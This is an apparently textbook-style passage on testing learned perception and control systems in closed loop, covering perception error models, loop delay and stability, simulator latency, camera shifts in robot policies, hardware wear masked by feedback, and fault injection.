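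Offline error, measured on recordings, predicted failures on the street poorly. For the camera network, a high-pass filter, which keeps edges and removes smooth areas, caused an average steering error of only 0.10 on recordings, but with the filter at full strength the car hit an obstacle near the end of the route. Simulated raindrops caused eight times as much error on recordings, but the car completed the route even with the raindrops at full strength. The LiDAR system showed similar reversals. When laser points were randomly removed, it found only 74% of the obstacles on average, but the car drove the route without failure. Impulse noise left more than 96% of detections intact but led to a failure at every strength.

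Some of the completed runs resemble the offset and the noise in the lane example. The car strayed from its normal path by similar amounts with raindrops (1.11 on average) and with histogram equalisation (1.27), which redistributes the brightness of a picture. But the steering command changed about four times as much from frame to frame with histogram equalisation. Measuring only how jerky the steering is would therefore make the raindrops look harmless.

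Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the camera network on altered images and report that it handled real rain, glare and a dirty windscreen better, and drove no worse in normal conditions. This seems to conflict with Malili's results. One possible reason is that the driving network receives only images, so it cannot rely on a measurement of the robot's position instead. The evidence is also more limited, with three runs per condition.

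### Replacing perception with an error model

Rendering realistic sensor data takes a lot of computing power, and the result may still differ from what real sensors produce. A perception error model avoids rendering by taking the simulator's list of objects and their true positions, then removing some objects and shifting others. The planning software receives the altered list as if it came from the car's own perception.

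Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, show how to fit such a model to data. They ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded scenes and compared its output with hand-labelled positions. They divided the surroundings of the car into zones, with rings 10 metres wide and sectors of 30 degrees, and each zone into four levels of visibility. For every combination they estimated seven numbers:

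- Two describe a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. They are the probability that the software detects an object it detected a moment ago, and the probability that it detects one it has just missed.
- Five describe a Gaussian error in distance and direction: two means, two spreads and a correlation.

Combinations with little data borrow from neighbouring zones.

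In 500 simulated runs for each set of sensors, a pedestrian stepped into the road. The car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the model fitted to camera data alone, and in none with the LiDAR model. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the LiDAR model, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision.

Such a model is valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with its real perception. As Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge, properly checking a model fitted to real data would require physical tests, and comparing error statistics is easier but weaker. Their model omits dropouts shorter than half a second, because the data were labelled only twice a second. It also draws a new position error for each object at every step, so errors don't persist beyond the average for the object's zone.

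### Why independent noise is too easy a test

The simplest error model draws a new, independent error for every frame. Feedback averages out such errors, as the calculation for the car showed, and long dropouts almost never occur in this model. Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row starting at a given frame is one in ten billion. If the miss rate is the same but the misses come in gaps that last ten frames on average, the probability is about 4%. At ten frames per second, ten misses in a row leave the object undetected for a full second.

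An earlier simulation study, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020), varied the miss rate and the length of the gaps in detection while a car followed another vehicle. Success rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and even with a low detection rate the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. In a scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian, independent position noise of up to 12% of the distance made little difference to safety. The camera errors in the 2023 study were far more harmful, perhaps because they were larger or because their average in a zone need not be zero.

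Short errors can still be dangerous when the planner needs a sequence of readings. In a variant of the jaywalking scenario, the software detected the pedestrian in every frame but often treated the detection as a new object, so it had no earlier position from which to calculate a speed. As the probability of this error approached one half, the car no longer braked. The LiDAR system on the Passat may have failed for a related reason. Its detection rate for vehicles within 5 metres stayed at 94% or more, but some vehicles disappeared and reappeared between frames, and Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect this kept the planner from settling on a path.

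Whether errors are independent depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception software, gives the example of a vehicle whose software repeatedly misjudges an oncoming car's position, miscalculates its speed as a result, and turns left in front of it. The paper treats the errors in successive frames as independent if they are caused by rain or snow interfering with the sensor. But if the cause is the oncoming car's reflective surface, the problem recurs in every frame, and multiplying the single-frame probabilities would greatly understate the risk.

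### From an error bound to a bound on the plant

Simulated runs sample only some of the possible sensor errors, but a calculation can cover all of them up to a given size. Suppose the error never exceeds r metres in either direction. If K is between 0 and 1 and the current offset is x, the next offset is at most (1 − K)|x| + Kr, so the car ends up within r metres of the centre whatever pattern the errors follow. At K = 1.5, the car ends up within 3r metres of the centre, and it reaches that limit if the errors alternate in sign at every step.

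The same calculation gives a range of possible positions after each step. If the car starts between 0.9 and 1.1 metres from the centre, with K = 0.5 and r = 0.1, it must be between 0.4 and 0.6 metres away after one step and between 0.15 and 0.35 after two. These ranges are called reachable sets. If none of them includes an unsafe position, the car is safe for as long as the error bound holds.

Engineers usually cannot prove a useful bound r on a neural network's error, so they estimate it from runs in which they also know the true state. Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound with a stated confidence. With 99 recorded runs, engineers take the largest error from each and sort these values. The error in a new run stays below the 95th smallest value at every recorded step with a probability of at least 95%. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) points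 out that errors within a run may depend on the state and on each other, because the method treats the whole run as a single sample. However, the new run must come from the same closed loop as the old ones. The bound may no longer hold if engineers change the gain, because the car then visits different states, or if the camera shifts in its mount after the recordings.

Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions and calculate a bound for each, because a single bound for all states has to cover the worst place on the track. They tested this on the model of the racing car as it took a corner, with 4,000 simulated runs and a required confidence of 95%. With the regional bounds, they showed that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.99 centimetres for an established method whose bounds vary with time instead of position. The gain was small, and each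 calculation took about 200 hours. In their other example, a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images, the reachable sets shrank by 21%, but the calculation took five times as long.

In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model missed detections as a Markov chain and add Gaussian noise to the measurements. They derive a condition that keeps the expected squared error of the plant bounded, and a formula for the bound. The condition can hold even if the car drifts away during missed detections, as long as they end soon enough. The analysis assumes a linear plant, switching rates that do not depend on the state, and zero-mean noise, so it does not cover a detector that fails at a particular distance or a persistent offset in the measurements.

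### Controllers designed for a known error

Engineers can also build the error bound into the controller. They often start with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive or zero wherever the plant is safe. The controller may choose any command that keeps h from falling too fast, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the plant approaches the boundary of the safe region. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) extends this rule to cases where the controller knows the state only to within an error bound. It reduces the permitted rate of fall by a margin proportional to that bound.

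Suppose the lane-keeping car must stay no more than 1 metre to the left of the centre, and its sideways speed equals the command u. If x is the car's offset to the left and h = 1 − x, the ordinary rule is u ≤ γ(1 − x), where γ sets how quickly the car may approach the edge. If the measured offset can be wrong by up to r metres, the rule becomes u ≤ γ(1 − r − measured offset), which has the same effect as moving the edge r metres closer. This works for a constant error as well as for noise that changes with each measurement, because the rule depends only on how large the error can be. If the effect of a command also depends on the state, the margin grows with the size of the command, so the controller must avoid strong commands when its measurements are poor.

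Dean and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe under this rule and demonstrate it on a simulated Segway. If the error bound is large, though, there may be no command that satisfies the rule. They mention that in practice controllers often relax the rule in that case, at a penalty, and the proof then no longer applies.

The error of a learned perception system may be small only near its training data. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) proves a bound on the error in that region, under smoothness assumptions, and designs the controller to keep the plant there. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) estimates a set of possible true states for each perceived state and trains the controller together with a barrier function for those sets. If training does not produce a safe controller, the method collects more samples from the perception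 system and repeats the process.

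## Delay between sensing and acting

So far, the lane-keeping car has had no loop delay (d = 0), so each command took effect before the next measurement. In a real machine, the plant keeps moving while the sensor measures, the computer calculates and the motor responds. Even a perfect measurement is therefore out of date by the time the machine acts on it.

### Where the delay arises

The loop delay is the sum of the times taken by each step from sensing to acting. The camera has to collect light for an image and send the image to the computer. The policy then needs time, called inference latency, to compute an action. If the policy runs on a remote server, the image and the action also have to cross a network. Finally, the motor takes time to respond, so the wheels turn slightly after the command arrives.

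For large networks, inference is often the longest part of the delay. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source VLA π0 takes about 100 milliseconds per inference on a consumer graphics card, and that some other models take over 300. A faster computer shortens the delay only if it is close by. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the latency of a newer model, π0.5, at about 73 milliseconds on a computer carried by the robot. A data-centre processor takes only 18 milliseconds, but a connection to a slow cloud region adds about 200.

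Engineers can measure a constant delay once and design for it. Jitter, variation in the delay from step to step, is harder to design for because the longest delays may be rare in tests and coincide with difficult situations. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, found an example in UniAD, one of the driving models compared earlier. When UniAD predicts a possible collision, it runs an extra optimisation that takes more than 150 milliseconds. The added delay typically comes when there is an obstacle ahead and the car has little time to react.

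### The lane-keeping car with delay

Suppose b = 1, K = 0.5 and d = 2, and the car starts 1 metre left of the centre. It stays there for two steps because no command has taken effect yet. Over the next two steps it moves to 0.5 metres left of the centre and then to the centre itself. Two commands that the policy computed at offsets of 1 and 0.5 metres have still not taken effect, and they carry the car to 0.75 metres right of the centre. It then swings back to 0.56 metres left of the centre, and the swings die out.

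With d = 3, three commands have yet to take effect when the car reaches the centre, and they move it 1.25 metres to the right. The next swings reach 1.5 metres to the left and 1.78 metres to the right, and they keep growing.

The border between these cases is a swing of constant size. Suppose the offset is x[k] = cos(ωk), where ω is the angle by which the wave advances per step. It then changes from one step to the next by

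x[k+1] − x[k] = −2·sin(ω/2)·sin(ω(k + ½)),

and the delayed command has to produce exactly this change, which means it must equal −bK·cos(ω(k − d)). A sine is a cosine that lags by a quarter of a cycle, so the two sides agree when ω(d + ½) = π/2 and bK = 2·sin(ω/2). The loop is therefore stable only while

bK < 2·sin(π/(2(2d + 1))).

The table also includes the effect of fresh sensor noise with variance σ². For d = 1, the variance of the true offset settles at K(1 + K)σ²/((1 − K)(2 + K)). A similar but longer calculation gives the value for d = 2.

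| Delay d | bK must be below | Variance of the offset at K = 0.5 | Standard deviation if σ = 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.33σ² | 0.17 m |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6σ² | 0.23 m |
| 2 | 0.618 | 1.67σ² | 0.39 m |
| 3 | 0.445 | grows without limit | – |

Feedback averages out part of the noise when there is no delay, but amplifies it when the delay is two steps (d = 2), so the car strays further from the centre than the size of the sensor error. The car would still pass a test with a perfect sensor because its swings die out, but the test would not show how close it is to instability. At d = 2, the car becomes unstable if the steering is 24% stronger than the model assumes, whereas without delay the steering would have to be four times as strong as assumed.

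Lowering the gain to K = 0.2 restores the margin. The car then remains stable with up to seven steps of delay, and the variance at d = 2 is only 0.17σ². But on the sloping road (w = 0.1), it settles 0.5 metres from its target instead of 0.2.

These figures assume that the policy issues a new command at every step, as it does when a cable or network only delays each command. El Asri, Laiche and colleagues (2025) point out in *RT-HCP* that slow inference also reduces the number of decisions the plant receives, because the policy cannot start on a new measurement until it has finished with the last one. If a computation takes two steps and the car repeats its last command in the meantime, each command acts for two steps. With K = 0.5, the car then swings between 1 and −1 forever, although it was stable with two steps of pure transmission delay.

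### Simulators that wait for the network

Many simulators leave out inference latency entirely. In the mode that its standard benchmarks use, the driving simulator CARLA pauses the simulated world until the policy returns a command, then advances it by one step. Taking ten seconds per image instead of ten milliseconds therefore doesn't change a network's score. Ji and colleagues note that Bench2Drive, the closed-loop driving benchmark from earlier sections, inherits this behaviour.

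Robot benchmarks can hide the effects of latency even if they do not pause while the policy computes. Wen and colleagues observe that in many benchmarks nothing moves unless the robot moves it, so a slow policy finishes later but rarely fails because of the delay.

CARLA can also run freely while the policy computes, but without a common clock the simulator may lose data or crash. Ji and colleagues therefore keep the waiting mode and add the missing time afterwards. They measure the inference time t of each frame and calculate how many control updates the car would have missed:

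n = max(0, int(t/Δt) − 1),

where Δt is the simulator's time step, usually 0.05 seconds, and int drops the decimals. The simulated world then advances by n + 1 frames while the car keeps its previous steering, throttle and brake. For t = 0.13 seconds, n is 1 and the car keeps its previous command for two frames.

By this formula, a model with an inference time of 0.09 seconds misses no updates, so the test is too lenient on moderately fast models. For their deployment estimates, Wen and colleagues instead round up to the next full control step, which errs on the strict side.

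### Driving with injected delay

Testers can also set the delay themselves and measure how performance changes. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with a driving system that normally takes 110 milliseconds per decision. After each decision, the CARLA simulator kept running under the old command for a fixed time before the new one took effect. The system drove the 220 Bench2Drive routes three times at each delay.

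| Injected delay | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms (simulator waits) | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% |

The 100-millisecond row is the closest to what the system would achieve on a real car, but the published comparison with other models uses the score of 80.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that closed-loop driving requires a latency of about 100 milliseconds, but their data do not establish such a precise limit because they tested nothing between 100 and 500. The system also started each decision only when the previous command took effect, so at 1,000 milliseconds it made one decision per second instead of ten. As with the lane-keeping car, both the delay and the lower decision rate can do harm, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

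In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) tested networks that turn a single camera image into driving commands. The car completed at least 92% of its routes with injected delays of up to 100 milliseconds. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 the car completed at most 8% of its routes. Each setting had only twelve runs, and the control period also grew with the delay from 100 milliseconds upwards. A drop this abrupt would be expected near a stability limit, but Weng and Yun did not check whether that was the cause.

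Delay also increases a car's stopping distance by the distance the car travels during the delay. At v metres per second, a delay of L seconds adds vL metres. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 150 milliseconds adds 3 metres.

Other models are far less sensitive to delay. Ji and colleagues ran UniAD on the same 220 routes at fixed decision rates. Its driving score was 32.9 at one decision per second, 39.5 at twenty and about 40 at thirty. UniAD fails many routes even at high decision rates, so delay may have less room to lower its score. The two teams also implemented the delay differently. A delay limit measured on one driving model is therefore a poor guide to the limit for another.

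The same experiments give some evidence on the effect of jitter. With its real, varying inference times, UniAD averaged 2.3 decisions per second and scored 30.7. At constant rates of two and three decisions per second, it scored 33.5 and 35.6. These scores are 2.8 and 4.9 points higher, whereas scores at neighbouring constant rates differ by at most about 2 points, so jitter itself probably did some harm. Removing the module that triggers the slow collision optimisation raised the score by 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute this gain to the absence of latency spikes, which is plausible, but the removal also changed the information available to the planner.

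### Robot arms and moving objects

VLALagBench offers the most detailed measurements for VLAs. Wen and colleagues took four simulated tasks that existing policies solve almost perfectly when nothing moves, and moved the target along a closed path at up to 0.2 metres per second:

- In the release task, the robot drops a package into a moving basket.
- In the set-down task, it places a bowl on a moving plate.
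- In the grasping task, it picks up a bowl from a moving cabinet.
- In the drawer task, it opens a drawer of the moving cabinet.

The experimenters tested the policies π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, with 200 runs for each combination of settings. The robot executed one action every 50 milliseconds. In the standard setting, it executed five actions from each action chunk. They added delays of up to 250 milliseconds and extended the time limit by the length of any pauses, so that a robot did not fail merely because it had waited.

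The effect of a given latency depends on what the robot does while the policy computes. In synchronous execution, the robot finishes its five actions and then stands still until the next chunk arrives. In asynchronous execution, it continues with actions from the old chunk. The benchmark includes two versions of asynchronous execution. The lazy version starts computing just early enough for the new chunk to arrive when the old actions run out, while the continuous version starts a new computation as soon as the previous one ends.

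To compare these modes, Wen and colleagues define observation staleness as the average time from capturing an image to executing an action computed from it. If inference takes L steps and the robot executes H actions per chunk, staleness is (H − 1)/2 + L steps for synchronous and lazy execution and (3L − 1)/2 steps for continuous execution.

| Execution mode | Pause per 5 actions at 100 ms latency | Staleness at 100 ms latency |
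|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Lazy asynchronous | none | 200 ms |
| Continuous asynchronous | none | 125 ms |

Even with zero latency, synchronous execution has a staleness of 100 milliseconds, because the later actions in a chunk are based on an image taken before the first action.

When π0.5 ran synchronously and the target moved at 0.1 metres per second, a latency of 100 milliseconds reduced success from 71.5% to 40.5% in the set-down task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in the grasping task. When the target hardly moved, even 200 milliseconds of latency changed success by only a few percentage points in any task.

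The bowl has to land within about 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and if the sensor data is 200 milliseconds older, the plate will have moved another 2 centimetres. The same error matters much less in the release task because the basket is 12 centimetres wide. In that task the pauses matter more, because at 200 milliseconds they slow the arm's approach by 34% and the basket moves out of reach.

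Latency makes a task harder in roughly the same way as a faster target does. Wen and colleagues use this to predict success at speed v from the success rate measured without latency at a higher speed, λv. The factor is

λ = 1 + a·(relative increase in staleness) + b·(pause steps per executed action),

where a and b are fitted separately for each policy and task (this b is unrelated to the car's actuator strength). For π0.5 in the set-down task, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. A synchronous latency of 100 milliseconds doubles the staleness and adds 0.4 pause steps per action, which gives λ ≈ 1.46. A plate at 0.1 metres per second is then about as difficult as a plate at 0.146 without latency. At latencies left out of the fit, the predictions for π0.5 had a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. The formula fitted GR00T less well, since that model already failed about half the release and set-down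 runs when the targets were almost still but started from unfamiliar positions.

These policies learned from demonstrations in which nothing moved, which might make them unusually sensitive to delay. Wen and colleagues also tested DynamicVLA, a policy trained on moving objects, in a second simulator. A latency of 240 milliseconds lowered the speed at which it succeeded in half its grasping runs from 0.080 to 0.047 metres per second. Pauses caused most of its losses in grasping, whereas staleness was the main cause for π0.5 in its grasping task. The main cause of failure depends on the policy as well as the task.

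A hardware test used an SO-101 robot arm with MolmoAct2. When objects were at rest, the arm succeeded in every run at every latency tested. When a small bag moved at 0.02 metres per second, the arm grasped it in three of five runs at a latency of 267 milliseconds and in none of five at 467 milliseconds. If latency made no difference, all three successes would occur at the lower latency about one time in twelve. The drop is in the same direction as in the simulations, but five runs per setting are too few to confirm the size of the effect.

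### Remedies and their costs

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses without requiring a faster computer. In the release task at 0.1 metres per second with 200 milliseconds of latency, Wen and colleagues found that switching from synchronous to lazy execution raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 57% to 92% for MolmoAct2, but only from 30% to 32% for GR00T. Continuous execution can also base actions on more recent images. With 50 milliseconds of latency, it did better in the set-down task than synchronous execution did with none.

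However, it needs more computations per second, and the robot changes plans more often, which can make its movements jerky. Asynchronous execution also did worse than synchronous execution in some settings. In the set-down task at the highest speed and a latency of 250 milliseconds, both asynchronous versions succeeded in about 7% of runs, compared with 19% for synchronous execution.

Real-time chunking smooths the transition from one chunk of actions to the next. It fixes the actions that the robot will execute while computing the new chunk, then generates the rest of the chunk to continue from them. But as Zhu and colleagues explain, the new chunk still relies on the observation from the start of the computation, so it cannot respond to anything that happens during the computation.

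SWIFT splits the policy into two networks that run asynchronously. A large network runs in the background and predicts how the scene will develop, taking about 940 milliseconds per update. A small network combines the large network's latest output with current camera images in 110 milliseconds. This setup requires two graphics processors, and the car must stand still briefly at the start while the background network collects its first images.

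Training can also take the delay into account. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, normally assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and the next action. This assumption fails during asynchronous execution, because commands already under way also move the robot. Zhu and colleagues add a small policy that steers the VLA and receives both the pending commands and a newer image as input. The image can be newer because the small policy can run after the VLA has interpreted its own images and instructions, which takes about two thirds of the computing time in a VLA such as π0. They report that robots learned with this method in cases where standard reinforcement learning failed. The result probably depends on the delay used in training, so a slower computer could require new training.

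Smaller models reduce the delay itself but may lose information that matters. When Weng and Yun shrank the camera image to three quarters of its width and height, the car's lane keeping hardly changed, but it ran many more red lights because traffic lights are small in the picture. Switching from the small image to the full one near traffic lights cut these violations from 42 to 15. They triggered the switch using the car's known distance to the lights, so a real car would need a map. In UniAD, removing the module that predicts other road users' movements clearly worsened the driving, although removing the module behind the latency spikes had improved it.

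Another option is to predict the state in which the action will take effect. With d = 3, the lane-keeping policy can add the expected effect of its three pending commands to the measured offset and react to the sum. If the car matches the model, the offset stays at 1 metre for three steps and then falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The variance due to sensor noise returns to 0.33σ². But the prediction leaves out disturbances during the delay. On the sloping road, it omits three pushes of 0.1 metres, so the car settles 0.5 metres from its target instead of 0.2, which is no better than with the lower gain.

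El Asri and colleagues control an inverted pendulum on a motor-driven arm. Their planner computes enough commands to last until the next plan is ready, and it uses a model of the pendulum to estimate the pendulum's state when that plan begins. If planning takes 45 milliseconds and the motor needs a command every 20 milliseconds, each plan must supply at least three commands. Longer sequences allow slower planning, but the pendulum runs longer without correction and errors in the model accumulate.

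### Timing in a test report

A test result applies only to the timing under which the tester obtained it, so the report should state at least the following:

- **The measured interval.** For SWIFT, Wang and colleagues started the clock when the images moved to the graphics processor and stopped it when the planned path came back. Their 110 milliseconds therefore exclude the camera and the steering.
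- **The spread of the delay,** on the computer that the product will use and in difficult scenes as well as easy ones. An average would conceal UniAD's slow frames. In the VLALagBench estimates, the figure for the robot's own computer is a median, while the graphics cards' figures are values that only 1% of computations exceed, which makes the robot's computer look better than it is.
- **The decision rate and execution mode,** including how many actions of each chunk the robot executes before it switches to a new one.
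- **The simulator's behaviour during inference.** The report should say whether the simulated world waited, which command the plant followed in the meantime, and how the tester rounded the delay to whole steps.
- **The speed of the plant and of anything it has to follow,** since a delay that is harmless with a stationary object may cause failure with a moving one.
- **The largest delay at which the system still passes.** For the lane-keeping car with K = 0.5, "stable at two steps" is correct but leaves out that a third step makes it diverge.

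If the safety case relies on a monitor and a fallback controller, the report should also state how long the monitor needs to raise an alarm and how long the controller needs to take over.

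## Changes after testing in the surroundings, the hardware and the component

A test result describes the loop as it was during the test. If the road, the car's parts or the policy changes afterwards, the loop may have a different gain or different errors from when it passed.

### Changed pictures and changed dynamics

Suppose the lane-keeping car passed its tests with b = 1, K = 0.5 and a loop delay of two steps (d = 2). Its owner then fits tyres with more grip, so the same steering command moves the car 30% further. This raises b to 1.3 and bK from 0.5 to 0.65, past the stability limit of 0.618 for this delay. A car that starts 1 metre left of the centre now swings to 1.18 metres on the right, then 1.28 on the left, then 1.37 on the right. The network is unchanged and would still output the same commands on any recording.

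The swings grow by about 1.5% per step, so they take 47 steps to double. A short drive that starts near the centre could easily end before anyone notices the swings.

Other changes, such as new lane paint, snow or a knock to the camera mount, affect what the camera sees but not how the car responds to steering, so they can harm the car only through the network's outputs. They may add an error e, as the askew camera did earlier, or change the gain. For example, if a replacement lens magnifies the picture by 30%, and the network estimates distances on the road directly from distances in the picture, its estimate is 1.3 metres when the car is 1 metre off centre. It then commands −0.65, and the car swings exactly as it did with the new tyres.

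The remedies differ, though. The change in the lens is visible in the picture, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs may find it, and engineers can correct the picture before the network receives it. To find the change in the tyres, someone has to compare how far the car moved with how far the commands should have moved it, because no single picture shows the change.

### Robot policies with a moved camera

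In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how moving a camera affects four VLAs. Each policy receives images from one camera on the robot's wrist and another outside the scene. They left the networks unchanged and moved only the outside camera, using 1,599 variants from LIBERO-Plus, a set of altered simulated manipulation tasks. The variants turn or tilt the camera, or change its distance and direction from the table.

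Homeward corrects for a moved camera by converting each new picture back into the old view before the policy receives it. It needs one reference picture from the original camera position. A published 3D vision network compares this with the current picture and estimates the camera's current position and the distance to what each pixel shows. Homeward then shifts each pixel to where the old camera would have seen it, fills gaps from the reference picture, and draws the robot's moving arm over the result using the measured joint angles.

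| Policy | Success, camera unmoved | Success, camera moved | Success, moved camera with Homeward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8% | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 76.5% | 95.1% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 68.0% | 91.2% |
| OpenVLA | 75.2% | 3.6% | 26.4% |

The first column comes from a separate set of 400 runs per policy. Without the correction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 22.0% of runs at the most severe of the benchmark's five levels.

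Lyu and colleagues also found that, with a moved camera, the first movements the policies planned were wrong by only 1 to 4 degrees in direction but by 17 to 28% in length. In the lane example, this would be mostly a gain error. A 28% increase would raise bK from 0.5 to 0.64, which is enough to make the car with two steps of delay unstable.

The last stage, drawing the arm, was essential because the 3D network reconstructed the table well but tore the thin, moving arm apart. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79.7% of runs with the uncorrected picture, 72.8% with a corrected picture that contained the torn arm, and 91.4% once the program drew the arm from its joint angles. A correction that makes most of the picture look right can therefore still make the robot perform worse, so engineers have to test the correction in the loop as well.

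Homeward can also fail in particular cases. In 53 variants where the only change was a camera set farther back, it misjudged the camera's position by more than 20 centimetres. In those variants, π0.5 succeeded in every run without Homeward but in only 67.9% of runs with it.

Training on many camera positions is another option. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further on more than 20,000 altered runs succeeded in 95.7% of the LIBERO-Plus camera variants, and adding Homeward lowered this to 91.1%. But when the camera moved along wider arcs that the extra training had not covered, the same network's success rate on the longest tasks was only 68.2%, and Homeward raised it to 83.3%. The extra training had extended the range of conditions the policy could handle, but tests within that range would not have shown where it ended.

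A camera can also keep moving during the task. When it drifted slowly from its original position, an estimate from the first picture soon went out of date, and π0.5 succeeded no more often with Homeward (66.1%) than without it (67.5%). Making a new estimate each time the policy planned raised the success rate to 82.5%.

Homeward adds about 0.21 seconds of computing each time the policy plans, and the simulator pauses during that time. To measure the effect of a delay without relying on this pause alone, Lyu and colleagues added 0.25 seconds in two tests. In the first, the robot held still for 0.25 seconds before every new action chunk. Success with Homeward changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that latency does little harm when the robot waits and its target hardly moves. In the second, the robot never waited, and the policy planned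 from pictures and joint angles that were 0.25 seconds old. Success fell by 15 to 48 percentage points for the uncorrected policies and by 38 to 70 for the corrected ones.

This happened because the robot had already left the state from which the policy planned, so the new chunk repeated motion the arm had just carried out. The lane-keeping car overshoots for the same reason when it doesn't account for commands that have yet to take effect. On a fast robot, such a correction achieves the gains in the table only if the robot pauses or the policy accounts for its own pending actions. All these results come from simulation.

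### How feedback hides worn hardware

Sensors get dirty and lose their calibration, motors and joints wear, and a stray electrical charge can change a stored number in a processor. Feedback compensates for many of these faults, which helps during operation but makes the faults hard to find.

On the sloping road, which pushes the car 0.1 metres to the left at each step, the car with K = 0.5 settles 0.2 metres off centre. Engineers usually remove such an offset with an integral term, a running sum of past offsets that the controller also steers against:

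u[k] = −K·x[k] − s[k]

s[k+1] = s[k] + 0.1·x[k]

The sum s keeps changing until the offset is zero. The car then stays in place only if the steering balances the slope, so b·s = w and the command settles at −w/b. With no delay, a new and a worn steering system give the following results.

| Actuator strength b | Final offset | Final command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (new) | 0 m | −0.1 |
| 0.5 (worn) | 0 m | −0.2 |

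After the steering loses half its strength, the car still drives exactly along the centre of the lane because the steering command doubles to compensate. If the loss is sudden, the car strays by up to 13 centimetres over a few steps and returns, much as it would after a gust of wind. If the loss is gradual, the deviation may be too small to notice. A test that checks only the car's final position misses the fault, but checking the steering command reveals it.

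The fault matters because it uses up the steering's reserve. If no command can exceed 0.25, a new car can withstand a push of up to 0.25 metres per step, but the worn car can withstand only half that. If a crosswind adds 0.05 to the slope's push of 0.1, the worn car moves at least 2.5 centimetres further off centre at every step, even with the steering at its limit.

A new car on a slope twice as steep would also need −0.2, so a large command does not prove wear. Engineers can tell the two apart by measuring the slope, or by having the car add a small extra command and seeing how far that moves it. An extra command of 0.1 moves the new car by 0.1 metres and the worn one by 0.05. Only a measurement independent of the camera can reveal the askew camera described earlier, so neither check finds it.

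Flight engineers saw this masking in the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, which adjusted its own gains during flight. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because of backup components and partly because the gains compensated. The controller also cancelled the changes in balance that extending the landing gear or flaps normally causes. The pilots liked this on the whole, but they were uneasy about losing a familiar sign that the gear or flaps had extended.

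### Putting faults in on purpose

Many faults are rare, so testers create them deliberately. In fault injection, they alter a sensor reading, a stored number or an actuator at a chosen moment and record how the whole system responds. Lambertenghi and colleagues, for example, added disturbances to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat.

For the lane-keeping car, a tester can try every single-bit error in the stored gain. Computers commonly store a number such as K = 0.5 in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the order of magnitude) and 23 for the fraction. The table shows what happens when one bit flips, with b = 1, d = 2 and no integral term.

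| Flipped bit | New value of K | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | Steers away from the centre |
| Highest exponent bit | About 10³⁸ | Commands the largest possible steering at once |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | Swings grow |
| Either of the two highest fraction bits | 0.75 or 0.625 | Swings grow |
| Any of the six other exponent bits | 0.125 or less | Returns slowly or hardly steers |
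| Any of the 21 other fraction bits | 0.5 to 0.5625 | Little change |

Five of the 32 errors make the loop unstable, and 21 are practically harmless. A careless test would miss the errors that weaken the steering. With K = 0.125, the car still returns to the centre of a flat road, but on the sloping road it settles 0.8 metres from the centre.

A network with a billion 32-bit numbers has 32 billion possible single-bit errors, so testers can only sample them. They also have to choose when each error occurs, since the same error may be harmless on a straight road and serious in a bend. They have to run the tests in closed loop and should record the commands as well as the plant's path, or they will miss faults like worn steering.

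Homeward provides an example with a learned robot policy. The program needs to know where the original camera stood, and Lyu and colleagues gave it slightly wrong values. Errors of up to 10 millimetres and 1 degree lowered the success rate by no more than 3.2 percentage points for any policy and task group they tried. With errors of 20 millimetres and 2 degrees, the success rate on the longest tasks fell from 71.1% to 58.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 92.4% to 86.6% for π0.5. Such results are useful for maintenance because they indicate how accurately someone has to measure the camera's position. But the error stayed constant within each run and had a random direction, so errors in a particular direction might lower the success rate more than these averages suggest.

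### A controller that adjusts its own gain

A component can adapt to changes in the plant instead of tolerating them. The X-15 seemed to need a component that adapted, because it flew from dense air, where a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply, to altitudes where the tail has almost no effect. In terms of the lane example, b varied enormously within a flight of about twelve minutes.

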